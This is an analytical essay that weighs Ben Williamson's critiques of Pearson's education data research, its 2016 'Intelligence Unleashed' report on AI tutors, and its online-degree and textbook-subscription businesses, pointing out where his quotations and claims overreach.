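# Ben Williamson's critique of Pearson, "Intelligence Unleashed" and commercial AI in education

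## Williamson, Pearson and the company's research on student data

Ben Williamson is a sociologist of education who studies how software, data and companies change what schools and universities do. Since the mid-2010s he has written repeatedly about Pearson, the world's largest educational publisher. He wrote first about its research on student data, then about "Intelligence Unleashed", its 2016 report in favour of AI tutoring, and later about its higher education business. Throughout this work, he worries that a company that sells lessons and tests, and also collects the data pupils generate while using them, may end up with a large say in what counts as learning.

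He began these studies as a lecturer at the University of Stirling in Scotland. According to BOLD's profile page, *Ben Williamson*, his research there dealt with the connections between education policy, scientific knowledge and digital technology. He had moved to the University of Edinburgh by the time of his *Making markets through digital platforms* (2020).

Williamson reads the research reports, websites, staff pages, press releases and interactive charts that Pearson publishes. He borrows this approach from sociologists who study "the social life of methods". They treat a research method as something with a history, which somebody designed for a purpose and which starts to change the thing it measures once people use it. If a government ranks schools on exam passes, for example, schools will concentrate on exam passes. Reading documents this way gives good evidence of what Pearson's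 people wanted and how they planned to get it, but poor evidence of effects. Williamson's early studies rest on documents alone, without interviews or classroom observation, so they can't establish that Pearson's research produced a new theory of learning or changed any government's policy.

Pearson dates from 1844. In *Digital methodologies of education governance*, Williamson (2016) reports that it had 2014 revenue of $7.9 billion, over 40,000 employees and operations in more than 70 countries. It was long a media group as well as a publisher of textbooks and tests, but from about 2012 it moved heavily into digital courses, online testing and data analysis. In 2015 it sold its interests in the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, estimates in *The Learning Curve of Pearson* (2015) that the sales freed more than a billion dollars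 for education.

Williamson and other researchers call Pearson an edu-business, meaning a company that sells education products and services for profit and also tries to shape education policy. When Education Week (2013), an American newspaper for schools, asked a Pearson interviewee whether the company's lobbyists and sales staff were seeking to influence policy and spending, the interviewee's answer began "I can't really respond". But on the website of its Learning Curve project, Pearson said it wanted to "help positively influence education policy at local, regional and national levels".

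### The Learning Curve

In November 2012, Pearson launched the Learning Curve, a public databank on the world's school systems. Michael Barber, Pearson's chief education adviser and a former head of the British Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, led the project. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that usually produces country forecasts and risk ratings for businesses and governments, compiled the data. Pearson owned 50% of that firm's parent company, according to a disclosure in Pearson's *The Learning Curve* (2012).

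The compilers drew on more than 60 existing datasets. Pearson's *The Learning Curve 2014* (2014) gives the coverage as 50 education systems and 2,500 data points. The figures include education inputs, such as public spending and pupils per teacher; results, such as test scores and graduation rates; and measures of the wider society, such as GDP and crime. Visitors to the website could map the figures, plot them over time and look for correlations.

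The part that made the news was a league table, the Global Index of Cognitive Skills and Educational Attainment. "Cognitive skills" sounds like a psychological measurement, but it meant scores in reading, maths and science on PISA, TIMSS and PIRLS, the big international school tests. "Educational attainment" meant literacy and graduation rates. To put such different quantities on one scale, the compilers converted each into a z-score:

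$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a country's figure, $\mu$ is the average across countries and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely countries spread around that average. A country one standard deviation above average scores 1, whether the indicator is maths or graduation rate, so the compilers could then weight the scores and add them up. Where a country had no figure, they sometimes estimated one, for example by regression or from regional averages.

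Wilson reported in *Pearson's Global Education Index Ranks U.S. 14th in Learning and Skill Attainment* that South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong took the top four places among 39 countries in the 2014 edition of the index, and that the United States came 14th. Pearson attributed the leaders' success to a "culture of accountability".

Williamson objects to the effects of publishing the numbers, not to how they were calculated. He argues that "commensuration", the sociological term for converting unlike things into a common number, turns education into something officials can calculate about, and that schools and ministries then adjust themselves to the calculations. The website let users change the weightings, which Barber described as letting the public play with the data. But the databank included only internationally comparable data, so users could do little with it except compare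 countries, which is the Economist Intelligence Unit's business.

Britain's result shows how much these choices affect the rankings. Britain came sixth overall, which the university-rankings company QS, in *Britain and the Global Index of Cognitive Skills and Educational Attainment*, attributed to strong attainment rates, especially in higher education. If the compilers had ranked countries on test scores alone, Britain would probably have placed lower. In their methodology notes, they conceded that building an index always involves "a number of subjective decisions". Williamson quotes this concession and complains that the glossy maps and rankings obscure it.

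It is unclear how much governments relied on any of this, and Williamson offers no case of a minister who changed course because of the index. The 2012 findings gave ministers little to act on anyway, because the compilers found few strong relationships between what countries put into education and what they got out.

### The data centre and the "theory gap"

Pearson's Center for Digital Data, Analytics and Adaptive Learning, also founded in 2012, studied individual learners. It was headed by John Behrens, an educational psychologist and statistician who had developed online courses and tests at the networking company Cisco. The fullest public account of the center's ideas is a report by Behrens and his colleague Kristen DiCerbo, a former school psychologist.

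*Impacts of the Digital Ocean on Education* (DiCerbo and Behrens, 2014) describes a shift from a "digital desert", in which schools learned about pupils mainly by stopping lessons to test them, to a "digital ocean", in which devices record what pupils do as they work and play. An e-book, for example, could log how long a child spends on each page and which words she looks up. DiCerbo and Behrens describe a cycle in which software records what a learner does, a person or a program looks for patterns in the record, and the result updates a lasting profile of the learner, which helps determine what she should do next.

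One of their examples is SimCityEDU, a classroom version of the city-building game. A log records a player opening the menus for roads and power, checking the air pollution map, then bulldozing a building. A researcher can label some of these moves "information" and others "intervention", count how much investigating the player did before acting, and test whether that count is related to skill at solving problems. Herold (2014), in *'Ocean' of Digital Data to Reshape Education, Pearson Report Predicts*, covered the report for the American schools press and expected some readers to find the vision compelling and others chilling.

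The "theory gap" comes from a paper that Behrens gave in 2013, in which he predicted that results from new kinds of data would pile up faster than researchers could build theories to make sense of them. DiCerbo and Behrens repeated the point in 2014, arguing that there would be a great deal of data and that much of it would record activities, such as solving a game or using a social network, for which no detailed theory yet existed. They hoped that the data would also help to fill the gap, noting that studies of tutoring software had already improved researchers' understanding of how boredom, frustration and confusion relate to learning.

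### Williamson's answer

Williamson replies that somebody has to decide on a database's categories before anything can go into it, and that software that learns to recognise patterns usually learns from examples a person has already labelled. He applies this to Knewton, a company whose software had powered many of Pearson's online products since 2011. Knewton's system recommended the next piece of content by following a "knowledge graph", a map of how concepts connect, and it could do so only after people had sorted the content into concepts. In *Who owns educational theory?* (2017), he traces the categories to learning science, a field rooted in psychology and cognitive science. Any "discovery" the software makes therefore already contains that field's assumptions about learning and success.

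This seems right, and the centre's examples support it better than most of the passages Williamson quotes. DiCerbo and Behrens suggest giving a computer records from experts and from novices and letting it work out rules to tell them apart, but somebody has to decide first who the experts are. They also describe a physics game, designed by the researcher Valerie Shute and her colleagues, in which players draw simple machines to move a ball to a balloon. If most players use a ramp and a springboard and a few use a lever, the designers might count the lever as evidence of creativity. They would then be relying on a theory they had before collecting any data, roughly that being creative means doing something unusual.

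In the 2016 article, though, Williamson goes further, writing that the centre's work is premised on the belief that patterns in data are meaningful without prior hypotheses or theoretical frameworks. He supports this with a general description of big data by the geographer Rob Kitchin, but Pearson's researchers wrote nearly the opposite. DiCerbo and Behrens call data "necessary, but not sufficient". They point out that recorded crime can rise when a city hires more police, so interpreting the numbers properly requires background knowledge. They also note that students who log in on the first day of a course tend to pass it, probably because they are motivated, and warn that making everyone log in wouldn't make everyone pass. They call for a "data humanities" to deal with ethics and the logic of inference.

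Williamson also wrongly credits DiCerbo and Behrens with a passage from Barber's foreword about data coming from pupils' daily activities as well as from yearly tests. The ellipsis in his quotation omits Barber's warning that the digital ocean alone will not bring these benefits. The misattribution does little harm to a study of the company's ambitions, since Barber was the more senior figure on policy. Williamson seems to have moved away from the stronger charge. In *Turning Digital Learning Into Intellectual Property* (2016), an essay for the Connected Learning Alliance, he writes that Pearson wanted to generate new theories rather than do without them, and by 2017 he directs the accusation at data science in general.

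He then turns to ownership. If new knowledge about learning comes from very large datasets, whoever holds the data and the algorithms decides what questions anyone can ask of them. Williamson calls such an organisation a "methodological gatekeeper". Few university education departments could match Pearson's resources, and Knewton's algorithms were proprietary. He expects a loop in which a company derives a theory from its data, builds the theory into software, sells the software to schools, and uses the data that comes back to show governments that the product works. The theory of learning then becomes intellectual property. He was blunter in *'Big data' makes an experiment out of education* (Williamson, 2018), where he calls students and teachers guinea pigs.

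The term "gatekeeper" only partly fits the centre. DiCerbo and Behrens released their report under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it, and Behrens kept publishing in academic journals while at Pearson, but outsiders couldn't inspect the pupils' records or the partners' code. Williamson's other case study in 2017 is a university laboratory, Stanford's Lytics Lab, so companies did not hold all the resources he describes. The clearest instance of gatekeeping in his material has little to do with big data. In 2014 Pearson, which also used PISA scores in the Learning Curve, won the tender to write the frameworks for the 2018 round of PISA. These documents define what the test measures, so Pearson helped decide what would count as achievement across dozens of countries, under a contract with the OECD, an intergovernmental body.

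Finally, Williamson says that through the twentieth century schools got their ideas about how children learn from psychologists. He expects this authority to pass from the social sciences to company data scientists. He also expects the change to affect pupils, because people tend to start seeing themselves in the terms a system uses to classify them. He points to British advisory groups that were urging schools and universities to adopt learning analytics, which uses students' data to track and predict their progress.

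Behrens and DiCerbo, however, both held doctorates in educational psychology. Williamson allows for this by calling the new field a hybrid of computing and psychology, but their training makes the change look less like one discipline displacing another and more like educational psychologists moving their work from universities into a company. His point about ownership still holds, but the prediction that data science would take over learning theory has held up less well so far. The gap that Behrens described was still open nearly a decade after the digital ocean report. Kitto (2023), in *Using causal models to bridge the divide between big data and educational theory*, finds that results from learning analytics often fail to connect with theoretical concepts, which makes them hard for teachers to trust or use.

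Pearson posted a version of Williamson's argument on its own blog and published a response to it. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes noted this with some surprise in *Educational data, Pearson and the 'theory gap'*.

Williamson reports that the centre appears to have closed in 2016, when Pearson restructured amid falling revenue and a declining reputation. He adds that the company remained committed to the work, and cites a partnership with IBM, announced that October, to put a virtual tutor into Pearson's courseware. The career of the centre's director, Behrens, supports this. According to his CV (2026), he left the centre in 2015 to found a data science laboratory at Pearson, which he ran until 2018, and then headed the company's AI product development until 2021.

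## The 2016 report "Intelligence Unleashed" and Williamson's reading of it

Pearson published *Intelligence Unleashed* in February 2016. Rose Luckin, Wayne Holmes, Mark Griffiths and Laurie Forcier wrote it to explain artificial intelligence in education (AIEd) to people outside the field, and to argue that schools should have much more of it. Luckin and Holmes were researchers at the UCL Knowledge Lab, part of University College London. Griffiths and Forcier worked at Pearson in the office of Michael Barber, who wrote the foreword.

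Williamson generally calls this "Pearson's report" and attributes its proposals to Pearson, although the authors state near the front that the opinions are theirs alone. Pearson was closer to the work than that disclaimer suggests. Griffiths's job was to bring research into Pearson's products, Forcier ran the series in which the report appeared, and the authors thanked a dozen other Pearson staff, including Behrens and DiCerbo. But Luckin had been writing about AIEd for over 20 years, a 2011 paper inspired the report, and many of the tools it describes came from universities. It looks more like a researchers' manifesto that suited Pearson than a company plan. Williamson later moved partway towards this view. In *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education* (2020), Williamson and Eynon call the report influential, credit it to "Luckin and coauthors" and discuss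 it as part of the academic field's history. A few pages later, however, they quote its description of tutoring software as Pearson's vision.

### What the authors proposed

Luckin and her co-authors complained that after nearly three decades of research, AIEd was still a cottage industry and most of its best ideas never left the laboratory.

The main proposal in "Intelligence Unleashed" was a tutor for every learner. Many educators think one-to-one teaching is the most effective kind, but no school system can afford a human tutor for each child. An intelligent tutoring system is software that imitates this kind of teaching by choosing tasks and feedback for each learner. Each teacher would also get an AI assistant that could mark work, find resources, and tutor a few children in fractions while the teacher helped others. Each learner would have a lifelong companion, stored in the cloud,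 that would call in specialist tutors or people when needed. The report made the claim, bold for 2016, that there were "no technical barriers" to such companions.

"Intelligence Unleashed" also proposed replacing what it called "stop-and-test" assessment with software that assesses pupils during games and group projects. It cited DiCerbo and Behrens's work on the "digital ocean" for this proposal.

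"Intelligence Unleashed" proposed something like the market for smartphone apps, with thousands of components that follow common data standards, each good at one subject or one kind of need, rather than a single giant system. To bring companies in, it suggested that governments and philanthropists guarantee a market for tools "shown to work in real life settings". It also suggested prizes, like the contest for driverless cars run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. No team finished the course in 2004, but five vehicles did a year later.

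### How the tutors would work

The tutoring systems that Luckin and colleagues favour contain three bodies of knowledge, which they call models. The domain model covers the subject, for example how to add fractions and which mistakes people commonly make. The pedagogical model covers teaching, such as when to offer a hint and when to let a pupil struggle. The learner model is a running record of what one pupil knows, does and feels.

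Suppose, to take an invented example, that a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The domain model includes the right answer, 5/6, and also a familiar error, "add the tops and add the bottoms", which produces exactly 2/5. Before this answer, the learner model put the chance that the pupil has this misconception at 0.3. A pupil who has it would write 2/5 with probability 0.8. A pupil who doesn't would write 2/5 with probability 0.05, perhaps through a slip. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

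$$P(\text{misconception} \mid 2/5) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.24}{0.275} \approx 0.87$$

The system stores the new estimate and uses the pedagogical model to select a response. It might display a question about whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2, since adding 1/3 to 1/2 can't give less than 1/2. A second mistake of the same kind, with the same probabilities, would raise the estimate to about 0.99.

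A teacher can look at a record like this, see why the software chose that question, and disagree with the choice. Luckin and her co-authors prefer explicit models for this reason. They note that many newer tutors rely on neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and whose choices can be hard to explain. Explicit models were already in use in the 1970s, when a system called BUGGY diagnosed mistakes in addition and subtraction from a library of known "bugs". At first, it could recognise only the bugs its programmers had listed. A later system for teaching fractions, iTalk2Learn, also tracked the pupil's emotional state.

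"Intelligence Unleashed" does give machine learning a role. Software would look for patterns in pupils' data and use them to improve the models. The report also expresses the hope that pooled data would eventually let deep learning refine a learner model that many products could share.

### Brain/code/space

Williamson wrote about the report in two essays in 2016, both pairing Pearson with the computing company IBM. In the first, *Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Systems and the Learning Brain*, he set aside the fear of superintelligent machines and cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks AI matters because ordinary devices keep getting better at particular tasks. Luckin and her co-authors also point out that general AI did not exist. The second essay, *IBM, Pearson and the Cognitive Infrastructure of Education*, came after the two companies became partners that October. Williamson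 made the full argument with Jessica Pykett of the University of Birmingham and Selena Nemorin of the London School of Economics, in a paper published online in 2017 and in print in 2018.

In *Biosocial spaces and neurocomputational governance* (2017), Williamson, Pykett and Nemorin introduce the term "brain/code/space". It extends "code/space", which the geographers Rob Kitchin and Martin Dodge use for a place that depends on software to work as intended. An airport check-in hall is one, because passengers can't check in when the system crashes. In a brain/code/space, the software also imitates aspects of the brain, and its designers mean it to change how people there think. A classroom would qualify if its lessons depended on brain-inspired software designed to change how pupils think.

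The three authors see this as a way of governing people. They connect it with "nudging", in which officials arrange choices so that people tend to pick the one the officials want, and with the policy fashion for explaining behaviour through the brain. They caution that such software may not have the effects its makers promise, and that researchers knew very little about how many schools were using it.

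The term fits IBM well. IBM employed neuroscientists, was designing chips to emulate the brain's networks, and wrote that its machines would "rewire the ways in which we learn". Downes reviewed an article that made much the same argument about the two companies. He thought the description of machine intelligence extending the brain was "exactly right", but he took it as good news because IBM's plans resembled a system he had been trying to build.

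Pearson's report is a much weaker example, because a list of common mistakes with fractions doesn't imitate a brain. Little of the report is about neuroscience. The main example is research by Paul Howard-Jones, which suggests that pupils learn better when they can't be sure of a reward for succeeding. Carol Dweck's psychological work on whether pupils believe they can become more intelligent gets as much attention. Williamson and colleagues also accuse both companies of confusing the brain's neural networks with artificial ones. But Luckin and her co-authors define artificial neural networks as resting on "a vastly simplified understanding" of the brain's networks, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation.

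Some quotations in the 2017 paper make the report look more neuroscientific than it is. One passage, cited to page 37, joins a sentence from that page about psychology and neuroscience to a sentence from page 42, which is in another chapter and concerns technology for children with specific learning difficulties. The paper also lists the components of AIEd as data analytics, machine learning, computer modelling, statistics, neural networks and neuroscience. Much of this list overlaps with a sentence in the report about finance and medical diagnosis. The paper never mentions the three models that Luckin and her co-authors place "at the heart of AIEd".

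A broader complaint behind all this is that these companies treat learning as information processing and neglect its social side. The point about social life is overstated as a criticism of "Intelligence Unleashed", which gives several pages to helping pupils work in groups. But the report also adopts the aim of making knowledge about teaching "computationally precise and explicit", and that has a drawback. The pupil who wrote 2/5 may have been thinking about football, where one goal from two shots and one goal from three do make two goals from five. A teacher who asked would find this out in a few seconds, whereas the software would record a probable misconception. This version of the complaint seems right, and it doesn't depend on any claim about brains.

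### Education for the economy

Williamson and colleagues also argue that Pearson and IBM value education mainly as a way of building human capital, people's skills and knowledge regarded as an economic asset. Luckin and her co-authors, however, write in the report that education has purposes "wider than getting a job", and mention discovering one's passions and being a moral person.

That passage is brief, though, and *Intelligence Unleashed* goes straight on to say that a good job is consistent with those purposes and is a central reason why governments pay for schools. The surrounding chapter takes its title from *The Race between Education and Technology*, a book by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. Earlier, the report cites an estimate that machines could take over about 47% of American jobs within a decade or two. It then uses a table to match each AIEd tool to the job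 market expected in 15 years. The table includes even empathy as something the economy will continue to value.

The human capital criticism is mostly fair, and a more careful reading would have made it stronger. The 2017 paper quotes the phrase "humans live and work alongside increasingly smart machines" as if it described Pearson's vision of schools. "Intelligence Unleashed" uses the phrase to describe the world that pupils will enter, and to argue that schools must achieve more than they ever have.

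### Government by real-time data

Williamson also objects to how officials could use this information. At present a ministry learns how its schools are doing mainly from periodic exams and international tests such as PISA. If tutoring software assessed every pupil continuously, officials could combine the results by class, school, district or country at any time. In his Connected Learning Alliance essay, Williamson calls this a "cognitive infrastructure of accountability" that would sink into the background of education. Pupils and teachers know when an exam is happening and can prepare for it, argue about it or, in some places, boycott it, all of which would be much harder with continuous assessment.

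To show that Pearson wanted this, Williamson quotes a passage from page 48 saying that AIEd's analysis would call into question "the need for international testing". He ends the quotation there, but the original sentence goes on to name two tests and add "at least in their current form". The same cut appears in the 2016 essay, the 2017 paper and the 2020 article with Eynon. It makes a suggestion that the tests might have to change read more like a call to scrap them.

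The missing words don't undermine Williamson's main point, however. Luckin and her co-authors openly recommend governing schools through constant measurement. They want continuous analysis "at every level", and they imagine software showing in real time that a school has problems and a team of experts then going in to fix them. Williamson goes too far only when he describes an automated system that makes the decisions. In the report, education officials study the data, look for causes and choose what to do, and they will need new skills for this work.

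"Intelligence Unleashed" does acknowledge some of the danger on a page about ethics. It mentions fears that a teaching assistant could become a "classroom spy" on teachers, and that a lifelong companion could keep a permanent record of a child's failures. It doesn't say how to prevent either, and the chapter on measuring school systems doesn't return to the subject. A promise to use the data only for teaching would be difficult to keep once a ministry found the data useful for inspection.

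### Who would control the data

In the last of his four criticisms, Williamson extends his earlier worry about gatekeepers from Pearson's research centre to the software in every classroom. Luckin and colleagues also raise this question: "Who owns the data, who can use it, for what purposes". They don't answer it, but their other proposals lean towards openness. They want developers to share components with researchers worldwide, and data standards that prioritise sharing and ethics.

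Williamson and colleagues leave most of this out. They quote the word "marketplace" but not the part about sharing, and when they quote page 48, they replace a clause about common data standards and data-sharing requirements with an ellipsis. Someone who read only their paper would think the report described a set of private systems.

Even so, this openness wouldn't remove the risk. Common standards let data move between products, but they don't determine who stores it, who may charge for access or who can inspect the algorithms. If most tutors came to rely on one shared learner model, whoever maintained it would have great influence over what counts as understanding fractions. The criticism therefore works as a warning about what could happen, but not as an account of what "Intelligence Unleashed" was meant to achieve.

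The 2017 paper overlooks the recommendation that would have helped its case most, the guaranteed market. Pearson sold digital courseware, and it had co-written and published advice that governments should guarantee demand for a related kind of product. "Intelligence Unleashed" required the tools to work in real classrooms and didn't reserve the market for Pearson, but a large company can pay for trials and sales staff more easily than a university laboratory can.

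Williamson also expects that institutions able to afford these systems would give their students an advantage over everyone else. "Intelligence Unleashed" raises the same worry, calling it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that says those who have will be given more. The report responds that prices will fall, and that AI assistants for parents should be available to all, with extra support for those who need it most.

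### The series and the place of teachers

The report was part of a series called Open Ideas, which Pearson describes as a home for independent thinking. Anna Hogan and Sam Sellar, two other researchers who study the company, examined the whole series in a chapter of Wyatt-Smith, Lingard and Heck's *Digital Disruption in Teaching and Testing* (2021). They found 16 papers from 2014 to 2018 and classed 10 as directly about digital learning. They concluded that Pearson was using the series to steer policy discussion in a direction that suited its digital business.

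Their count is a little high, because one of the 10 papers is about unequal access to universities around the world and mainly recommends collecting better data on who gets in. Without it, the count is nine out of 16, still more than half. Hogan and Sellar didn't assess the quality of the papers' evidence, and a list of topics can't show whether any policymaker took the advice. But the list does suggest that "Intelligence Unleashed" was not an isolated case, which gives some support to Williamson's habit of treating the report as Pearson's own.

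They also sum up the series by saying that algorithms, not teachers, will set the curriculum, assess learning and report results. That is unfair to Luckin and her co-authors, who write that they "do not see a future in which AIEd replaces teachers" and want teachers to help design the software. They make an exception for places with no qualified teacher, where they argue it would be wrong not to use the technology, and they cite a forecast that 33 countries still wouldn't have enough primary teachers by 2030. A government short of money could apply that exception much more widely.

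### What Luckin and Holmes have said since

Luckin has continued to advocate AI in education, while putting more emphasis on what people can do that machines can't. In a later talk, *Is education ready for AI*, she recalled that researchers once thought they had solved intelligence when a computer won at chess, but then found that seeing was much harder to automate. She concluded that schools shouldn't concentrate on what AI can do. By 2020, in a passage that Williamson and Eynon quote, she was predicting that AI would make it possible to "extend, develop and measure the complexity of human intelligence". Holmes, writing with Maya Bialik and Charles Fadel in 2019, distinguished AI tools for classrooms from the use of AI to study and measure learning, two aims that the 2016 report had largely treated as one.

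## How Pearson makes markets in higher education

In *Making markets through digital platforms*, published online in March 2020 and in print in 2021, Williamson asks how Pearson creates demand for digital products that most universities and students had managed without. His evidence is a large archive of texts from 2012 to 2019, mostly Pearson's own, including annual reports, press releases, interviews, market research and product pages. The paper is about digital platforms and doesn't cite "Intelligence Unleashed". It discusses AI in software that forecasts which jobs will grow, adapts course material to each student or matches students to careers.

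### How people make a market

Caliskan and Callon (2010), in *Economization, part 2*, treat a market as something people have to build, rather than something that arises wherever there are willing buyers and sellers. They suggest studying this work from five angles: the goods, the "agencies" that take part, the encounters between them, the prices, and the upkeep of the market.

To create a market for online master's degrees, somebody first has to turn teaching into a package with a fixed length and content, so that buyers know what they are getting. Caliskan and Callon call this "pacifying" the good. Companies and analysts, with their software, then compete to define what makes such a degree valuable. Buyers and sellers need somewhere to meet, such as a trade fair or a website, and they have to agree on a price. Somebody then has to maintain the market so that it keeps making money.

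A market device is any tool that helps make a market, such as a survey, a price formula or a platform. Williamson also uses the idea of performativity, which is that descriptions and calculations of a market help create what they describe. For example, if a website values a house at £300,000, the seller may ask for that much and buyers may offer close to it, so the estimate helps produce the price.

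Williamson combines this theory with platform capitalism, Nick Srnicek's term for business built on owning digital platforms and extracting data from their users. He also uses the term "(e)valuation" because he thinks Pearson combines judging how well universities perform with putting a money value on them. A league table judges performance and a market forecast estimates money value, but the two are linked because a university that climbs the table can attract more fee-paying students.

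### The "Gen Z" customer

A profit warning in 2017 wiped about £2 billion off Pearson's stock market value. The company's later annual reports gave detailed figures for a recovery based on digital products. Williamson treats these figures as market devices because they made the company's future look predictable enough for shareholders to invest in.

Williamson makes a similar argument about Pearson's customers. He writes that in 2018 the company commissioned a survey of 11,000 people in 19 countries and used it to describe its market as "Gen Z", young people who would rather pay for access to things than own them. Pearson could then design a product for them.

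Williamson conflates two surveys here. Pearson's *The Global Learner Survey* (2019) covers 11,083 people aged 16 to 70, questioned by a polling firm in May 2019, so young people were only a subgroup. "Beyond Millennials", which Pearson (2018) released the previous August, was the survey that compared Gen Z (ages 14 to 23) with older adults. Its sample was 2,587 people, all in the United States, according to Kidscreen's *Study* (2018). The young respondents ranked YouTube far above books as a way to learn, but ranked teachers higher still.

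The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. Williamson suggests that Pearson developed its streaming model in response to the 19-country survey, but he also quotes company executives talking about "the Spotify generation" in an article from April 2018, before Pearson had published either survey. The company may have had earlier unpublished research, but the published surveys look more like support for a decision it had already made.

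That would still make them market devices, and the 2019 survey contains better evidence of this than the passages Williamson uses. In the foreword, Pearson's chief executive, John Fallon, concludes that online degrees, virtual schooling and short credentials can meet learners' needs. Pearson sold the first two. The survey answers were more mixed. Worldwide, 68% agreed that a vocational qualification was more likely than a university degree to lead to a good job, but more than 70% in every country or region surveyed also agreed that a degree gives people an advantage in getting a good job. Pearson put its results under the heading "People are moving beyond traditional learning". The pollsters also recruited everyone through online panels, which probably raised the share of people who expected digital learning to become normal.

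### Investment and political connections

Williamson also describes how Pearson acquired the expertise to shape a market. In 2019 it launched Pearson Ventures, a $50 million fund to invest in young companies. Pearson wanted to make money from the fund and to learn about new technologies and business models. The sum was small for a company with annual sales of £4.1 billion, so the fund is better evidence of Pearson's wish to keep up with new ideas than of its power over the sector.

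Williamson's main political example is Michael Barber, who in 2017 became the first chair of the Office for Students, the universities regulator. Williamson says the move shows how Pearson "sought to secure political advantage". He mistakenly describes the office as regulating the whole UK, when it regulates only England. He also says Barber joined Pearson in 2012, but Barber joined in September 2011, according to the Institute for Government's *Michael Barber*.

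Barber's appointment as chair of the Office for Students is also weak evidence of a Pearson strategy. He had worked for the British government from 1997 to 2005, long before he joined the company. Pearson announced in November 2016 that he would leave to continue working with governments. The following February, the Department for Education's *Preferred candidate for Chair of Office for Students announced* (2017) said he had been chosen through an open recruitment process. Nick Hillman, who directed a higher education think tank, called him "a great expert on the delivery of public services" in *Michael Barber’s appointment as Chair of the Office for Students*.

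There were still reasons to worry about the appointment. *Former Blair aide Sir Michael Barber picked to lead new higher education regulator* (Civil Service World, 2017) cited a 2013 report in which Barber had called for a "radical and urgent transformation" of universities to suit "the new student consumer". Pearson also had its own college in London, and *How the global edu-business Pearson is making higher education markets* (Williamson, 2019) describes Pearson as the only company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London stock market, to deliver degrees. So the new regulator's chair had recently worked for a company with a direct interest in the sector. But Williamson doesn't identify any decision by the regulator that favoured Pearson. "Intelligence Unleashed", which called for a guaranteed market, would be a more direct example of a company asking government to create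 demand.

### Forecasting jobs

In 2017, Pearson published "The Future of Skills" with the innovation charity Nesta and the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford. The study forecast demand for occupations in 2030. Experts first judged the prospects of particular jobs, and the researchers used these judgements to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples. The data described each job by 120 skills, abilities and types of knowledge, so the program could extend the experts' judgements to all the other occupations. The researchers found that skills in dealing with people and in complex thinking were associated with jobs forecast to grow.

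A year later, Pearson and JFF, an American organisation that works on jobs and training, released "Demand Driven Education". It recommended that universities teach the skills most in demand and help students "rapidly convert learning to earning". It also raised the possibility of using AI to match students with careers. Pearson's 2018 annual report listed "career-driven learning" among the market trends behind its plans.

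The documents show Pearson telling universities which skills would matter and then offering to sell them help with teaching those skills. This gave Pearson a reason to make the need sound urgent. The skills were so broad that almost any university could claim to teach them already. Williamson concludes that Pearson was making labour markets, which goes too far because he doesn't show that any employer hired differently because of Pearson's forecasts.

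### Renting the textbook

American students had been renting textbooks cheaply from Amazon instead of buying them new. Pearson earns nothing when a used book is resold, but it can charge every new student for a digital subscription. Pearson's *Annual report and accounts 2018* (2019) told shareholders that "access not ownership models" would make the company's revenue more predictable.

The Global Learning Platform was supposed to bring this together in one system that would stream course material, personalise it, and let Pearson update it at any time. The company's chief technology officer compared it to Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. Williamson's archive covers only the platform's planning and announcement.

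Williamson says that Pearson set its prices carefully to make renting a paper book less attractive. This is his clearest example of price-setting, though most companies do the same when a rival undercuts them. Students who used to own or resell a textbook would lose that option under a subscription, but students who only wanted it for one term might save money.

### Online degrees for a share of the fees

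Online program management (OPM) is a service in which a company builds and runs a university's online degrees, often for a share of the fees. The company usually recruits the students and helps keep them enrolled, while the university awards the degree. Williamson puts the company's usual share at 50–60%. Pearson's *Frequently asked questions*, a 2018 sales sheet for university finance officers, gives 45–65%, and adds that Pearson would sometimes "act as a bank" and take more.

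Suppose 200 students each pay £10,000 a year for an online master's, a total of £2 million. The company takes 50–60%, or £1.0–1.2 million, and the university has £0.8–1.0 million left to pay for teaching and everything else. If the numbers stayed the same for ten years, the company would collect £10–12 million, from which it would have to recover its initial investment and pay for recruitment.

If the university wanted to run the degree alone after five years, it would keep all the fees but would have to find the next 200 students itself, which the company's staff have been doing. If only 80 enrolled in the first year, the university would collect £0.8 million, no more than it got under the 60% deal, and it would still have to pay for the advertising. By then it might also have hired lecturers who depend on this income. It could easily renew the contract even if it thought the company's share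 was too high.

This is roughly what Williamson means by dependence and "lock-in". He reports that Pearson had 57 client institutions in 2018 and that many universities had signed ten-year contracts. Pearson's own counts vary from 35 partner institutions in the sales sheet to "more than 40 academic partners" early in the annual report, so the figures probably cover different kinds of client. Long contracts were normal in the industry. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, found that fee-sharing deals typically lasted six to ten years, and that some renewed automatically or were very hard to leave. Pearson's sales sheet says that either side could end a partnership if the services missed agreed targets, but it doesn't mention a way out for a university that simply found a better offer.

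Williamson attributes lock-in largely to proprietary software and algorithms. In the example, though, the university depends on the company mostly because of the contract and because it has no recruitment staff of its own. Pearson's *Addressing the myths and realities of going online* (2019) supports this reading. It tells finance officers that marketing and recruitment cost far more than developing courses, and that these costs never end. OPM in this form looks more like ordinary outsourcing than like the business of Google or Facebook.

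Pearson's defence was that it took on the risk. Starting a serious online programme usually cost at least a million dollars, it said, and even a healthy programme might take three to five years to break even. If too few students enrolled, the company lost its investment. A university willing to put up more of the money could negotiate a smaller share for Pearson. The defence is reasonable when a university has no spare capital, and Pearson's 50–60% share isn't all profit.

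The other argument was wider access. The annual report features Jordan Davis, a 19-year-old who was studying cybersecurity at Maryville University while working full time. Universities with OPM contracts also advertised flexible study, and an online degree can suit people who have jobs or live far from a campus. Pearson quoted the consultancy Eduventures, which found that universities with OPM partners had, on average, increased enrolment more than their peers. But universities that were already keen to grow may have been more likely to hire a partner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the partners contributed.

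The fee share also gives Pearson an incentive to enroll more students. Bloomberg Government's *Online Push By Colleges Could Be Gold Rush for Private Companies* raised the possibility that companies whose revenue depends on student numbers would recruit aggressively and let quality fall. Pearson replied that it made money only if students were qualified and stayed enrolled. That gives the company a reason to prevent dropouts, but students can stay enrolled without learning much.

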